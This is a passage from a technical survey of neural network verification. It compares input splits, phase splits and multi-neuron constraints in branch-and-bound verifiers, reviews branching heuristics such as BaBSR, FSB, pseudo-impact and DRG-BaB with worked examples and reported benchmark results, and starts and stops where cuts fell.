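which is slightly too high. The verifier cuts this half again, at x2 = 0. Where x2 ≥ 0, the sum neuron is now always active, and the bound is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5. This reaches exactly 2.5 at (1, 1), which is just good enough. The quarter with x2 ≤ 0 is its mirror image. The finished tree has three leaves, as many as with phase splits.

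Verifiers cut in the middle only by convention. If the verifier cuts x1 at 1/2 instead, the bound is about 2.14 on the left and 2.4 on the right, so a single cut proves the property. Any cut between 1/3 and about 0.71 would work. Both neurons remain unstable on both sides, so the predicate x1 ≥ 1/2 does not fix any phase, but it gives a shorter proof than any sequence of phase splits. There are infinitely many such cuts, and a verifier that always halves a range considers only one per input at each step.

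An input cut can tighten bounds throughout the network, because the verifier can recompute every neuron's range from the smaller region. Bunel and colleagues point out that a phase split may not tighten the bounds in layers before the split neuron. But each input cut tightens the bounds less as the number of inputs grows. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to 5 inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by 10%. If the inputs are the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the same cut narrows it by about 0.06%, and halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 pieces. A phase split removes one neuron's triangle completely, however many inputs there are.

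The experiments by Bunel and colleagues broadly fit this picture. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, their best input-splitting method solved 98.40% of 188 queries within an hour. Reluplex, which splits phases, solved 79.26% in two hours. But most of this gap had other causes, because two of their methods that differed mainly in the type of split performed about equally well.

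The order changed on MNIST images, where a phase-splitting method called BaBSR did best and the input-splitting method fell well behind. One reason is that the input-splitting method bounds both halves of every possible cut before choosing one, which means computing 1,568 bounds for 784 pixels. But four other phase-splitting methods, including Reluplex and Planet, solved none of the easier image queries in 100 seconds.

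Input splitting is not always the better choice for networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which neurons in the same layer were highly correlated, and the input-splitting methods did worst on these networks.

Letting more inputs vary can also increase the number of ReLU phases to split on. In an experiment in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, an average of 17.2 of 2,068 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406.2 were unstable when all of them could. Phase splits still suit images because each split has a substantial effect, even though there are many phases to split on.

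### The phase of a deep neuron

Splitting the phase of a first-layer neuron also cuts the input space. The sum neuron is active where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line or, with more inputs, a hyperplane. Splitting the neuron's phase therefore cuts the square diagonally.

The active region of a deeper neuron need not be a half-space. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives z = y − 1, where y is the output of the running example. At (0, 1) and (0, −1), y is 1, so z is 0 and the neuron is active. At their midpoint, (0, 0), z is −1 and the neuron is inactive. A half-space that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so this neuron's active region cannot be a half-space. Its boundary runs from (0, −1) to (1/2, −1/2), then to (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), with a bend wherever a first-layer neuron changes phase.

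The verifier has the list of phases in advance, but a phase can correspond to a complicated region of inputs that nobody has worked out. This weakens the objection that phases are not really predicates.

It also makes such a predicate hard to use, because the verifier can't just shrink the input ranges to match it. Plain bound propagation drops the split's inequality. As Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett explain in *Closing the Loop* (2026), β-CROWN, a 2021 method that gave α,β-CROWN part of its name, keeps the inequality with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on constraints.

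*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses the same technique. The verifier works backwards from the output as usual. When it reaches the layer of a split neuron, it has a lower bound that is a linear expression in the values entering that layer. If the split made neuron j inactive, then z_j ≤ 0 throughout the subproblem, and the verifier adds βz_j to the expression, with any β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in the subproblem, so the result is still a valid lower bound. For an active neuron, the verifier subtracts βz_j instead. It then continues back to the inputs and adjusts β by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

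Xu and colleagues' example, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], shows the effect. With the first neuron inactive, the plain bound was f ≥ −(x + 1)/2, which is −1 at worst. Adding βx with β = 1/2 gives

f ≥ −(x + 1)/2 + x/2 = −1/2

for every x, which restores the bound from before the split. If the second neuron is then made active, f = −x, and adding x gives a bound of exactly 0. Ferrari and colleagues note that once every neuron is split, the best multipliers give exact bounds, so this method also makes the verifier complete.

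### Longer lists

Some recent verifiers use predicates other than phases and cuts on a single input. Hjort and Rezine cut the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (2026). Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs as x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y in [0, 1]. The output never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2.

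After the range of x is halved n times, the piece next to x = 1 still has an upper bound of 1 + 1/(2^n + 1). Cutting y as well doesn't help, because any rectangle with its corner at (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line y = x. A verifier limited to such cuts could prove that the output is at most 1.1, but never that it is at most 1. A single cut along y = x makes the neuron linear on each side, so the output is y on one side and x on the other.

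DCut finds these hyperplanes with bound propagation, which gives each neuron lower and upper bounds that are linear in the inputs. A neuron must be active where its lower bound is at least 0 and inactive where its upper bound is at most 0. For a deep neuron, the phase may remain unknown in a gap between these two regions, so DCut creates up to three subproblems.

This comes close to what would distinguish abstraction refinement from ordinary search, since DCut derives a new inequality from a bound that was too weak and uses it to continue the proof. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input at a time, on 93.53% of queries. On one query, DCut closed 64 subproblems and ReluVal closed 33,000. But DCut was faster on only 11.58% of queries, because it solves linear programs to place its cuts. Hjort and Rezine didn't compare it with a current phase-splitting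 verifier, so it is still unclear whether such cuts are better than phase splits.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's inputs in two runs. Phases also cannot always express this predicate, because either input may be larger when the neuron is active in both runs. The paper compared these splits with two methods that split individual phases. The table counts the queries that each approach solved after the shared bounding method had failed.

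| Test set | Splits on differences | Splits on phases, two methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 12 and 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 23 and 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 6 and 8 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 33 | 24 and 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 28 and 31 |

The CIFAR-10 result depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. Splits on differences solved 5 queries at the smallest distance, where each phase method solved 16, and 8 at the largest, where each phase method solved 4. The paper attributes this to the wider range of each difference at larger distances, which gives a split more error to remove. Splitting on differences cannot guarantee a complete proof, but it solved more queries on four of the five test sets, so a list of predicates that guarantees completeness is not always the most useful one when time is limited.

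Other activation functions make the list infinite. The sigmoid function is a smooth S-shaped curve, so no cut divides it into straight pieces. A cut still helps, because two lines fit a short piece of the curve more closely than the whole. But the verifier must choose where to cut as well as which neuron, and it may cut the same neuron repeatedly. GenBaB, a 2025 method for splitting general activation functions, handles such cases. Ferrari and colleagues note that branch and bound gives a complete verifier only for piecewise linear activations.

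Akinwande and colleagues combine several kinds of split to verify physical systems that a network controls. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can fix a neuron's phase or cut the range of a state variable, such as a position, at a particular time step. It places these cuts on a grid chosen in advance. Each grid cell has its own linear bounds on the system's nonlinear behaviour, and CLIPPER saves time by merging them into one looser pair of bounds over a whole region. Akinwande and colleagues prove that a cut tightens only the merged bounds and leaves each cell's bounds unchanged. This fits the idea that a split helps by letting a fixed kind of approximation work on smaller pieces.

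### Predicates discovered from failures

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, discover predicates while verifying a network. The network is a policy that chooses an action at each step of a planning problem, such as stacking blocks or solving a sliding puzzle. They check whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state. Because the policy acts repeatedly, the system they verify has loops, which a single pass through a network lacks.

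The tool starts with no predicates and searches for an abstract path to an unsafe state. When it finds one, it tests whether the path is real. The path may be spurious because the environment does not allow it, or because the policy would choose a different action in some state s on the path. In the second case, the abstraction has grouped s with another state, w, in which the policy does choose the required action. The tool adds predicates that separate the two. If a variable v is 3 in s and 5 in w, it adds v < 5. It also translates the new predicate back through the earlier steps of the path, so if the previous action added 1 to v, it adds v < 4 for the state before that action.

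Vinzent and colleagues applied the tool to 27 policies, each with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. It proved 14 safe and found unsafe paths for 6 within 12 hours per policy. The proofs used between 19 and 128 predicates. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none safe, although it sometimes found an unsafe path much faster.

Even here the supply of predicates is effectively finite, because every variable is an integer with a limited range. The tool still discovers its predicates, because it builds each one from the states at which a path failed. Choosing a phase is a weaker operation, since the predicate already exists and the verifier decides only when to use it. I would therefore call phases real predicates, but ones that a phase-splitting verifier selects rather than discovers.

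The discovered predicates also describe the environment rather than the inside of the network. Vinzent and colleagues say the ideal predicates would describe exactly where the policy switches between actions, but they leave such predicates to future work. The tool checks individual abstract steps by calling Marabou, which analyzes the network by splitting phases. A single verifier can thus combine predicate discovery and selection at different levels.

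### Adding constraints instead of cases

All the methods so far refine an approximation by dividing a problem into cases. A multi-neuron relaxation refines it by adding constraints that relate several neurons, and these hold in every case. In the running example, let z_s and z_d be the values entering the sum and difference neurons, and a_s and a_d their outputs. The two separate triangles give

a_s + a_d ≤ (z_s + z_d)/2 + 2,

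but a stronger constraint is also true:

a_s + a_d ≤ (z_s + z_d)/2 + 1.

Since z_s + z_d = 2x1, the stronger constraint gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2 and proves the property without a split.

Ferrari and colleagues add such constraints to branch and bound in a verifier called MN-BaB. It enforces both the constraints and the splits as linear inequalities with adjustable multipliers. A split's inequality holds in only one part of the problem, so the verifier must also solve the other part, but a joint constraint holds everywhere and creates no second subproblem.

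They tested each technique separately on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using two networks with the same architecture. The second was trained with stronger regularisation, which can make a network easier to verify. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image.

| Method | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 30 in 0.4 s | 58 in 0.7 s |
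| joint constraints only | 39 in 13.2 s | 61 in 4.1 s |
| phase splits only | 42 in 247.1 s | 61 in 78.3 s |
| both | 47 in 212.8 s | 63 in 65.5 s |

On the second network, joint constraints alone verified as many images as splitting did, in about a twentieth of the time. The times exaggerate the advantage of joint constraints, because a verifier that cannot split stops as soon as its bound fails, while one that can split continues until it finishes or runs out of time. The number of subproblems is a fairer measure. To reach the same bound, the verifier needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems with joint constraints than without them.

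Splitting can also help produce a joint constraint. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose two or three neurons, bound a joint expression under each combination of their phases, and keep the weakest bound. In the running example, the expression could be a_s + a_d − (z_s + z_d)/2.

| Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Expression | Maximum |
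| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| active | active | x1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −x2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 | 1 |

The maximum is 1 in every case, which proves the stronger constraint above. The verifier can discard the four cases and keep one inequality. In general this loses information, because the inequality captures only what is true in every case. A phase split preserves the detail by keeping the cases separate, but the verifier then has to continue the proof in each one.

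Shmuel and Katz choose the neurons with a modified branching heuristic, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting probably also has a separate relaxation that is too loose. They added the method to Marabou and ran it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST classifiers, many of which used activation functions other than ReLU. Marabou solved 202 queries on its own and 301 with joint constraints on a few selected neurons. With joint constraints on nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because generating these constraints took so long.

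These results are evidence that a network's abstraction can be refined without splitting, though a split is still one way to refine it. Splits also remain necessary in general, since Mao and colleagues proved that even very tight convex relaxations can fail to prove a true property. Shmuel and Katz use both methods. They compute joint constraints only once, before the search, because repeating the calculation in every subproblem would take too much computation. Marabou then goes back to single-neuron bounds and splits whatever it still cannot prove.

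## How verifiers choose the next split

A phase-splitting verifier picks its predicates from a fixed list, so the order in which it picks them largely determines how long the proof takes. The best order gives the smallest search tree, but finding it would in practice require growing and comparing many trees, so verifiers use a branching heuristic instead.

A heuristic can look for the split that would tighten the bound most, or for the neuron that caused the current failure. The second approach is closer to CEGAR because it starts from the spurious counterexample.

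In integer programming, the ideal form of the first approach is called full strong branching. As *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains, the solver tries every possible split, bounds all the resulting subproblems, and keeps the split that gives the best chance of discarding some of them. With 3,000 unstable neurons, each decision would require computing 6,000 bounds. Several of the heuristics below approximate this method with less computation.

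### Width

The running example is too symmetric to separate the heuristics, so we use a lopsided variant. The inputs again range over [−1, 1], the output is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 2·ReLU((x1 − x2)/2)

and the property is y ≤ 3.6. The true maximum is 3. The first neuron's input lies in [−1, 3] and the second's in [−1, 1], so we call them the wide and the narrow neuron. Their triangles give

y ≤ 1.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 2.5,

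which reaches 4 at (1, 1), so the verifier has to split.

The simplest rule picks the neuron with the largest range, u − l. The ranges here are 4 and 2, so it picks the wide neuron. The rule takes no extra computation, but its choice depends on how the network is written. Writing the second term as ¼·ReLU(4(x1 − x2)) leaves the function unchanged but stretches the narrow neuron's range from 2 to 8, so the rule picks that neuron instead.

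Input splits are more often chosen by width. The basic input-splitting method of Bunel and colleagues halves the input with the longest range. *ReCIPH* instead finds the inputs that most influence the output, using linear relations the verifier has already computed. On benchmarks that included the ACAS Xu networks, this reduced the number of subproblems by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

### BaBSR estimates the improvement

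BaBSR, the phase-splitting method that did best on images in the experiments by Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Four numbers go into a neuron's score:

- λ, the amount by which the upper bound on y rises per unit of the neuron's output;
- b, the constant added to the neuron's input;
- s = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper line;
- h = −ul/(u − l), the height of the triangle at z = 0.

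The score is

|min(sλb, (s − 1)λb) + h·max(λ, 0)|.

When λ is positive, the upper line adds a constant of sλb + hλ to the bound. Making the neuron inactive removes this constant, while making it active replaces the constant with λb, which reduces it by (s − 1)λb + hλ. The formula takes the smaller of these two reductions.

For the wide neuron, λ = 1, b = 1 and s = h = 3/4, so the score is min(0.75, −0.25) + 0.75 = 0.5. For the narrow neuron, λ = 2, b = 0 and s = h = 1/2, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1. BaBSR picks the narrow neuron, and rescaling that neuron would not change its score.

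A single backward pass through the network gives λ for every neuron, so BaBSR can score thousands of neurons with about as much computation as one bound requires. The estimate is rough because it ignores how the split changes the coefficients of the inputs. When all the scores are close to zero, Bunel and colleagues treat them as unreliable and suggest another rule, such as a random choice that favours certain layers.

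Researchers still adapt this method to new kinds of split. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* derives a similar score for splits on the difference between two runs by working out which terms of the bound each split would change.

### DeepSplit adds the effect on later layers

A split also narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers, which makes their triangles smaller. BaBSR leaves this out, but *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) includes it in its score and calls it the indirect effect.

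Their verifier attaches an error term to each relaxed neuron and carries it forward through the network. Let ε(j, m) be the error that neuron j contributes to the input of a later neuron m. The score is

score(j) = direct(j) + Σ α(j, m)·score(m), summed over all later hidden neurons m.

The direct part is the error that j itself adds to the output bound. The fraction α(j, m) estimates how much of m's own error splitting j would remove. It equals ε(j, m)/u_m when the error is positive and ε(j, m)/l_m when it is negative.

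Suppose neuron m has the range [−1, 0.5] and j contributes an error of 0.2. Removing that error would lower m's upper bound to 0.3, which is 40% of the way to 0, where m would become stable. So α = 0.4, and if m's score is 1, j's score rises by 0.4. The verifier makes no trial splits. It computes scores backwards from the last hidden layer, so it already has score(m) when it scores j.

The lopsided example has only one hidden layer, so there is no indirect effect. Each neuron's direct score is its triangle height times its output weight, which gives 0.75 for the wide neuron and 1 for the narrow one.

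Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect part on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a limit of 30 minutes per query. The verifier solved 75 queries with or without it, but removing it raised the average number of branches from 8,643 to 174,040 and the time used from 31.6 to 429.9 seconds. Removing one of the verifier's two bounding methods raised the average to 1,470,569 branches and left three more queries unsolved, so better bounds mattered even more than better split choices on this network.

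### FSB tries a shortlist

*Improved Branch and Bound* introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses rough scores only to shortlist splits. It then applies one-step lookahead by trying each split on the list, bounding both sides, and keeping the split whose worse side has the best bound.

On the example, the trial splits give these bounds:

- **Wide neuron active:** y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 2, at most 4.
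- **Wide neuron inactive:** y ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1, at most 2.
- **Narrow neuron active:** y ≤ 1.75x1 − 0.25x2 + 1.5, at most 3.5.
- **Narrow neuron inactive:** y ≤ 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 + 1.5, at most 3.

Splitting the narrow neuron proves y ≤ 3.6 at once, while splitting the wide neuron leaves an upper bound of 4 on y on one side, so the verifier would have to split that side again.

| | Wide neuron | Narrow neuron |
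| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | 4 | 2 |
| BaBSR score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worse bound after the split | 4 | 3.5 |
| Measured improvement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaves in the finished tree | 3 | 2 |

BaBSR ranked the neurons correctly but overestimated both improvements by 0.5. On the active side, the slope of the neuron's line rises to 1, which increases the bound again. BaBSR does not count this increase.

FSB shortlists at most two neurons per layer, the one with the highest modified BaBSR score and the one with the highest h·max(λ, 0), which is the triangle's contribution alone. The modified score replaces one extreme with the other inside the BaBSR formula. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes this change as favouring splits that help on both sides, but the formula as printed takes the larger of the two savings. In the example, this gives 1.5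 for the wide neuron and 1 for the narrow one, so the modified score alone would choose the wide neuron, which is the worse split. The narrow neuron gets onto the shortlist through the second score, 1 against 0.75, and the trial splits, which provide the balance between the two sides, then select it.

To choose a split, FSB runs one backward pass and computes up to four bounds per hidden layer. It limits computation by using a fast bounding method for these trials, even if the verifier uses a slower one for the actual subproblems.

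### Looking two splits ahead

A split that looks good at first may lead to difficult subproblems later. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trials to further levels. The method makes a trial split, chooses a second split on each side using a heuristic that takes less compute, and combines the scores of the four resulting subproblems. FSB is the special case with one level.

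At two levels, each candidate takes up to six rounds of bound propagation, so 15 candidates take up to 90. Davis and colleagues therefore use the method only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice duplicates the most work, and then return to the usual heuristic.

They implemented it differently in two verifiers. In α,β-CROWN, the score combines the width of a neuron's range, its distance from zero and its estimated influence on the output. In Marabou, the score counts the neurons whose phases become fixed. If a split fixes a neurons on one side and b on the other, its score is

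ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five on each side gives about 2.3, and fixing nine on one side and one on the other gives about 0.8, so the formula favours balanced splits. If a fact holds on both sides of a trial split, Marabou can also keep it as a lemma.

The Marabou tests had a 30-minute limit. NAP contains queries about patterns of neuron activity, and NN4Sys contains queries about networks used in computer systems. The MNIST rows give the number of hidden layers and neurons per layer.

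| Test set | Queries | BaBSR, alone / with lookahead | Pseudo-impact, alone / with lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAP | 235 | 30 / 47 | 19 / 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 / 80 | 82 / 94 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 / 192 | 130 / 141 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 / 369 | 405 / 407 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 / 286 | 298 / 295 |
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 / 254 | 240 / 240 |

The headline result, 57% more queries solved, comes from adding lookahead to BaBSR on the NAP queries. Over all six sets, lookahead increased the number of queries solved by 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact, Marabou's own heuristic. The NAP result also depends on the settings. Lookahead solved 36 or 45 queries with other depth settings and 39 with 20 candidates instead of 10, all more than the 30 that BaBSR solved alone.

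Lookahead saves time mainly on hard queries. It raised the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds on one easy NAP query, but cut it from 538 to 66 seconds, including 7 seconds of lookahead, on a hard NN4Sys query.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 queries about image classifiers and FSB solved 617, with time limits of 200 to 450 seconds. Lookahead reduced the average time on solved queries by 4% to 22%, depending on the network. A second level of lookahead evidently adds much less when the verifier already uses one level.

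### Pseudo-impact learns from the search for a violation

Marabou gets its branching scores from a different calculation. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) defines the error of a ReLU with input z and output a as

min(a − z, a).

Inside the triangle, each ReLU's error is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the ReLU's output is correct. Marabou searches for a point that satisfies the relaxed constraints, violates the property and has a total error of zero, which makes it a real counterexample.

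The total error is not a linear function, so Marabou guesses a phase for each neuron and uses a − z for the active ones and a for the inactive ones. A linear program can then find the smallest total. Marabou changes the guess for one randomly chosen neuron, solves again, and records the change Δ in the smallest total. It updates that neuron's pseudo-impact (PI), which starts at 0, by the rule

new PI = γ·(old PI) + (1 − γ)·Δ.

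The experiments used γ = 0.5. When the search stops without success, Marabou splits the neuron with the highest PI. Computing this score takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already solved the linear programs. The score is inaccurate at first, so Marabou uses a fixed order for the first few levels of the tree.

In the lopsided example, suppose that Marabou first guesses that both neurons are active. The smallest total error at which y reaches 3.6 is then 0.3. Changing the guess for the narrow neuron leaves this error at 0.3, while changing the guess for the wide neuron raises it to 1.9. The wide neuron's PI becomes 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and the narrow neuron's stays at 0. Pseudo-impact therefore selects the wide neuron, unlike BaBSR and FSB. This choice is partly reasonable, because a violation is much less plausible when the wide neuron is inactive and that branch closes easily,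 but the branch where it is active is still as hard as the original problem.

In the 2022 paper's test on 990 queries with a one-hour limit, pseudo-impact solved 730, while a rule that estimates how many bounds a split would tighten solved 711. The search for low-error points made a much larger difference, since the older rule solved only 463 queries without it.

### Learned heuristics

Strong branching is too slow to use at every step, but researchers can record the decisions it makes on some problems and train a model to imitate them. A 2020 method did this with a graph neural network, which takes the verified network's structure as input. Henriksen and Lomuscio note that the method had been shown to work only on networks with fewer than 7,000 ReLUs. FSB later performed about as well without training, according to *Improved Branch and Bound*.

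Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Their model receives each unstable neuron's bounds and its scores under several existing heuristics, along with the depth of the tree and the number of splits so far. It chooses a neuron and which of its phases to explore first. When the subtree below that choice is finished, the model receives a penalty equal to

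(splits made in the subtree) / (2^k − 1),

where k was the number of neurons still unfixed before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits the subtree could have needed. With k = 10, a subtree that closed after 31 splits gives a penalty of 31/1,023, or about 0.03. The model thus learns directly from tree size, which bound improvement only approximates.

Learning from scratch took too much computation, so Swisa and Katz first trained the model to imitate existing heuristics and then let it learn by trial and error. They trained one model for the standard ACAS Xu safety properties and another for robustness queries on one ACAS Xu network, using about 5% of the queries in each case. The table shows results on the rest, with a one-hour limit. Timeouts count as one hour in the averages. The Polarity rule prioritizes neurons whose range is most evenly balanced around 0.

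| Heuristic | 170 safety queries: solved, average time | 2,970 robustness queries: solved, average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 147, 693 s | 2,848, 328 s |
| Polarity | 143, 771 s | 2,826, 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145, 776 s | 2,794, 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107, 1,347 s | 2,407, 750 s |

All four used pseudo-impact's strategy for the first three splits, so the table compares choices deeper in the tree. The learned rule solved the most queries on both sets, but only slightly more than the best simple rule. It needed slightly more iterations of Marabou's main loop than polarity did, about 839,000 against 795,000 on the safety queries, so it wasn't faster because it took fewer steps.

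Each model took about two hours to train. Using the trained models instead of polarity saved roughly 4 hours in total on the safety queries and 17 hours on the robustness queries. Training can therefore save time overall when someone has many queries about the same network, which is the use Swisa and Katz intended. They have not yet shown that a trained model transfers to other networks.

### Bound improvement and the cause of the failure

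The table sorts the heuristics by what they look for. The costs are in addition to the work of bounding the subproblem itself.

| Heuristic | Main information | Cost per decision | What it looks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width | l and u | almost none | wide ranges |
| BaBSR | output weights, biases, triangles | one backward pass | bound improvement |
| DeepSplit | errors carried between layers | no trial splits | bound improvement, including later layers |
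| FSB | trial splits | up to four bounds per hidden layer, plus a backward pass | measured bound improvement |
| Lookahead in α,β-CROWN | trial splits over two levels | up to 90 bounds | tighter bounds |
| Lookahead in Marabou | trial splits over two levels | up to 60 rounds of bound propagation | fixed phases |
| Pseudo-impact | errors at points that violate the property | almost none | effect on the search for a violation |
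| Learned rule of Swisa and Katz | bounds and other heuristics' scores | one run of a trained model | a small subtree |

Most of these rules choose splits to tighten bounds. Pseudo-impact comes closer to the cause of the failure because it uses errors at points that violate the property. But it averages over many such points, and it measures the effect of changing a guess rather than the error at one counterexample. Swisa and Katz mention a simpler rule based on the current failure, which picks the neuron whose values in the relaxed solution violate the ReLU most.

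BaBSR, DeepSplit and FSB also depend on the property. The weight λ in BaBSR comes from the output being bounded, so a different property gives different weights. If a property gave the narrow neuron an output weight of 0.5 instead of 2, its BaBSR score would fall from 1 to 0.25 and BaBSR would choose the wide neuron. DeepSplit's direct score varies with the property in the same way, and FSB measures the output bound itself. Of the rules in the table, width most clearly disregards the property.

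What BaBSR lacks is the location of the failure. Suppose that the narrow neuron's output weight is 4 and the property is y ≤ 5.2. The narrow neuron's score rises to 2, so BaBSR still chooses it. The upper bound is now

y ≤ 1.75x1 − 0.25x2 + 3.5,

and its worst point has moved from (1, 1) to (1, −1), where it is 5.5. At that point the narrow neuron's input is 1, the end of its range, where the triangle is exact. The whole error of 0.5 comes from the wide neuron. Splitting the wide neuron lowers the worse bound to 5 and finishes the proof, whereas splitting the narrow one leaves it at 5.5.

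Trying both splits and measuring the resulting bounds would identify the right neuron in both versions of the example, without using the counterexample. If a neuron's triangle is exact at the worst point, splitting that neuron leaves the bound at that point unchanged on one side, so the worse of the two bounds cannot improve. This holds in a network with one hidden layer when the split doesn't narrow any other neuron's range. In deeper networks, a split can also help by shrinking later triangles, so the neuron with the largest error at the worst point may not be the best one to split.

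Measuring the bound improvement can therefore reveal the cause of a failure indirectly, but only if the verifier tries splitting the right neuron. In the second version of the example, FSB would not. The narrow neuron scores 2 on both shortlist scores, while the wide neuron scores 1.5 and 0.75, so FSB tries only the narrow one and makes the same choice as BaBSR. A recent score called the directional relaxation gap is computed from the worst point itself and needs no trial splits.

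### What current verifiers use

According to Davis and colleagues, FSB is the best heuristic currently implemented in α,β-CROWN and pseudo-impact is the best in Marabou, and these are the verifiers' standard rules for phase splits. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) also describes pseudo-impact as the rule Marabou's core uses.

Neither rule covers every case. Configuration files reproduced by MathWorks and the verification platform CAISAR show that the α,β-CROWN team turns on input splitting for the low-dimensional ACAS Xu networks, with a method called "naive". For activation functions other than ReLU, α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT can use rules such as ReCIPH to split the inputs of small networks, and that it splits neurons in larger ones.

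α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Marabou did not take part, and a competition between whole tools would not separate FSB from pseudo-impact anyway. The controlled tests inside Marabou give no overall winner. Pseudo-impact beat BaBSR on three of the six sets used by Davis and colleagues and lost on the other three, and on ACAS Xu it solved fewer queries than any other rule that Swisa and Katz tried.

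## Whether spurious counterexamples choose better splits

None of the standard branching heuristics directly uses the point where the proof failed. Li and colleagues argue that this discards the most useful information a failed bound provides. Tools that merge neurons already use the spurious counterexample to decide which neuron to separate, and Li and colleagues want phase-splitting verifiers to do the same. They built DRG-BaB, a version of α,β-CROWN that runs branch and bound as a CEGAR loop.

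When a bound fails to prove the property, DRG-BaB takes the worst point of the relaxed network as a candidate counterexample and runs the real network on it. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier splits the neuron that contributes most to the error at that point.

A linear program could find the worst point exactly, but linear programming solvers usually run on the CPU and would delay the thousands of subproblems that a GPU handles in parallel. An attack on the real network is fast, but a failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property, which doesn't show why the relaxation was too loose. DRG-BaB therefore uses the closed form from the running example, which sets each input to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient in the bound.

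This formula finds the worst point of the whole input box, but after a phase split the subproblem covers only part of the box. In the lopsided network y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) + 2·ReLU((x1 − x2)/2), when the first (wide) neuron is inactive, the bound is y ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1, and its worst point is (1, −1). The wide neuron's input there is 1, so the neuron is active and the point is outside the subproblem. The bound is still good enough to close this branch, but in a branch that stays open, the verifier may choose its next split from a point that earlier splits have already excluded.

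### The directional relaxation gap

Let A be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the lower bound on f, the output that must stay positive, and let z* be the neuron's input at the worst point. If A is negative, a larger output from this neuron makes f smaller, so the verifier has replaced the neuron with the upper line of its triangle. The neuron's score is then

|A| × (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

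The factor in brackets is the directional relaxation gap. If A is zero or positive, the gap counts as zero.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = 2.5 − y, so A is −1 for both neurons. At the worst point, (1, −1), the upper line gives the sum neuron an output of 1 instead of the true 0, so its score is 1. The difference neuron's triangle is exact there, so its score is 0, and DRG-BaB splits the sum neuron.

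The score also makes the right choice in both versions of the lopsided example.

| Narrow neuron's output weight | Property | Worst point | Wide neuron's score | Narrow neuron's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | y ≤ 3.6 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | y ≤ 5.2 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

In each version, splitting the neuron with the higher score finishes the proof at once. BaBSR, which estimates the improvement in the bound, and FSB, which tries out a shortlist of splits, both choose the narrow neuron in the second version and need more splits.

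The score ignores errors in the lower line because α,β-CROWN can adjust that line's slope, α, whereas the range of the neuron's input fixes the upper line completely. Li and colleagues reason that splits should target the errors the optimiser cannot reduce.

But an adjustable line can still cause all the error. In Xu and colleagues' example, f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the best slope for the first neuron is 1/2, which makes the bound −1/2 for every x. At both ends of the range, the second neuron's upper line is exact, so all the error comes from the first neuron's lower line. Both neurons therefore score 0 there, although the bound has failed and a split would help.

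### What removing a counterexample guarantees

In software model checking, a refinement step must rule out the counterexample that prompted it. Beyer and Löwe's definition requires the refined analysis to be precise enough not to explore the same infeasible path again. This requirement, called the progress property, prevents the refinement loop from returning the same false alarm repeatedly.

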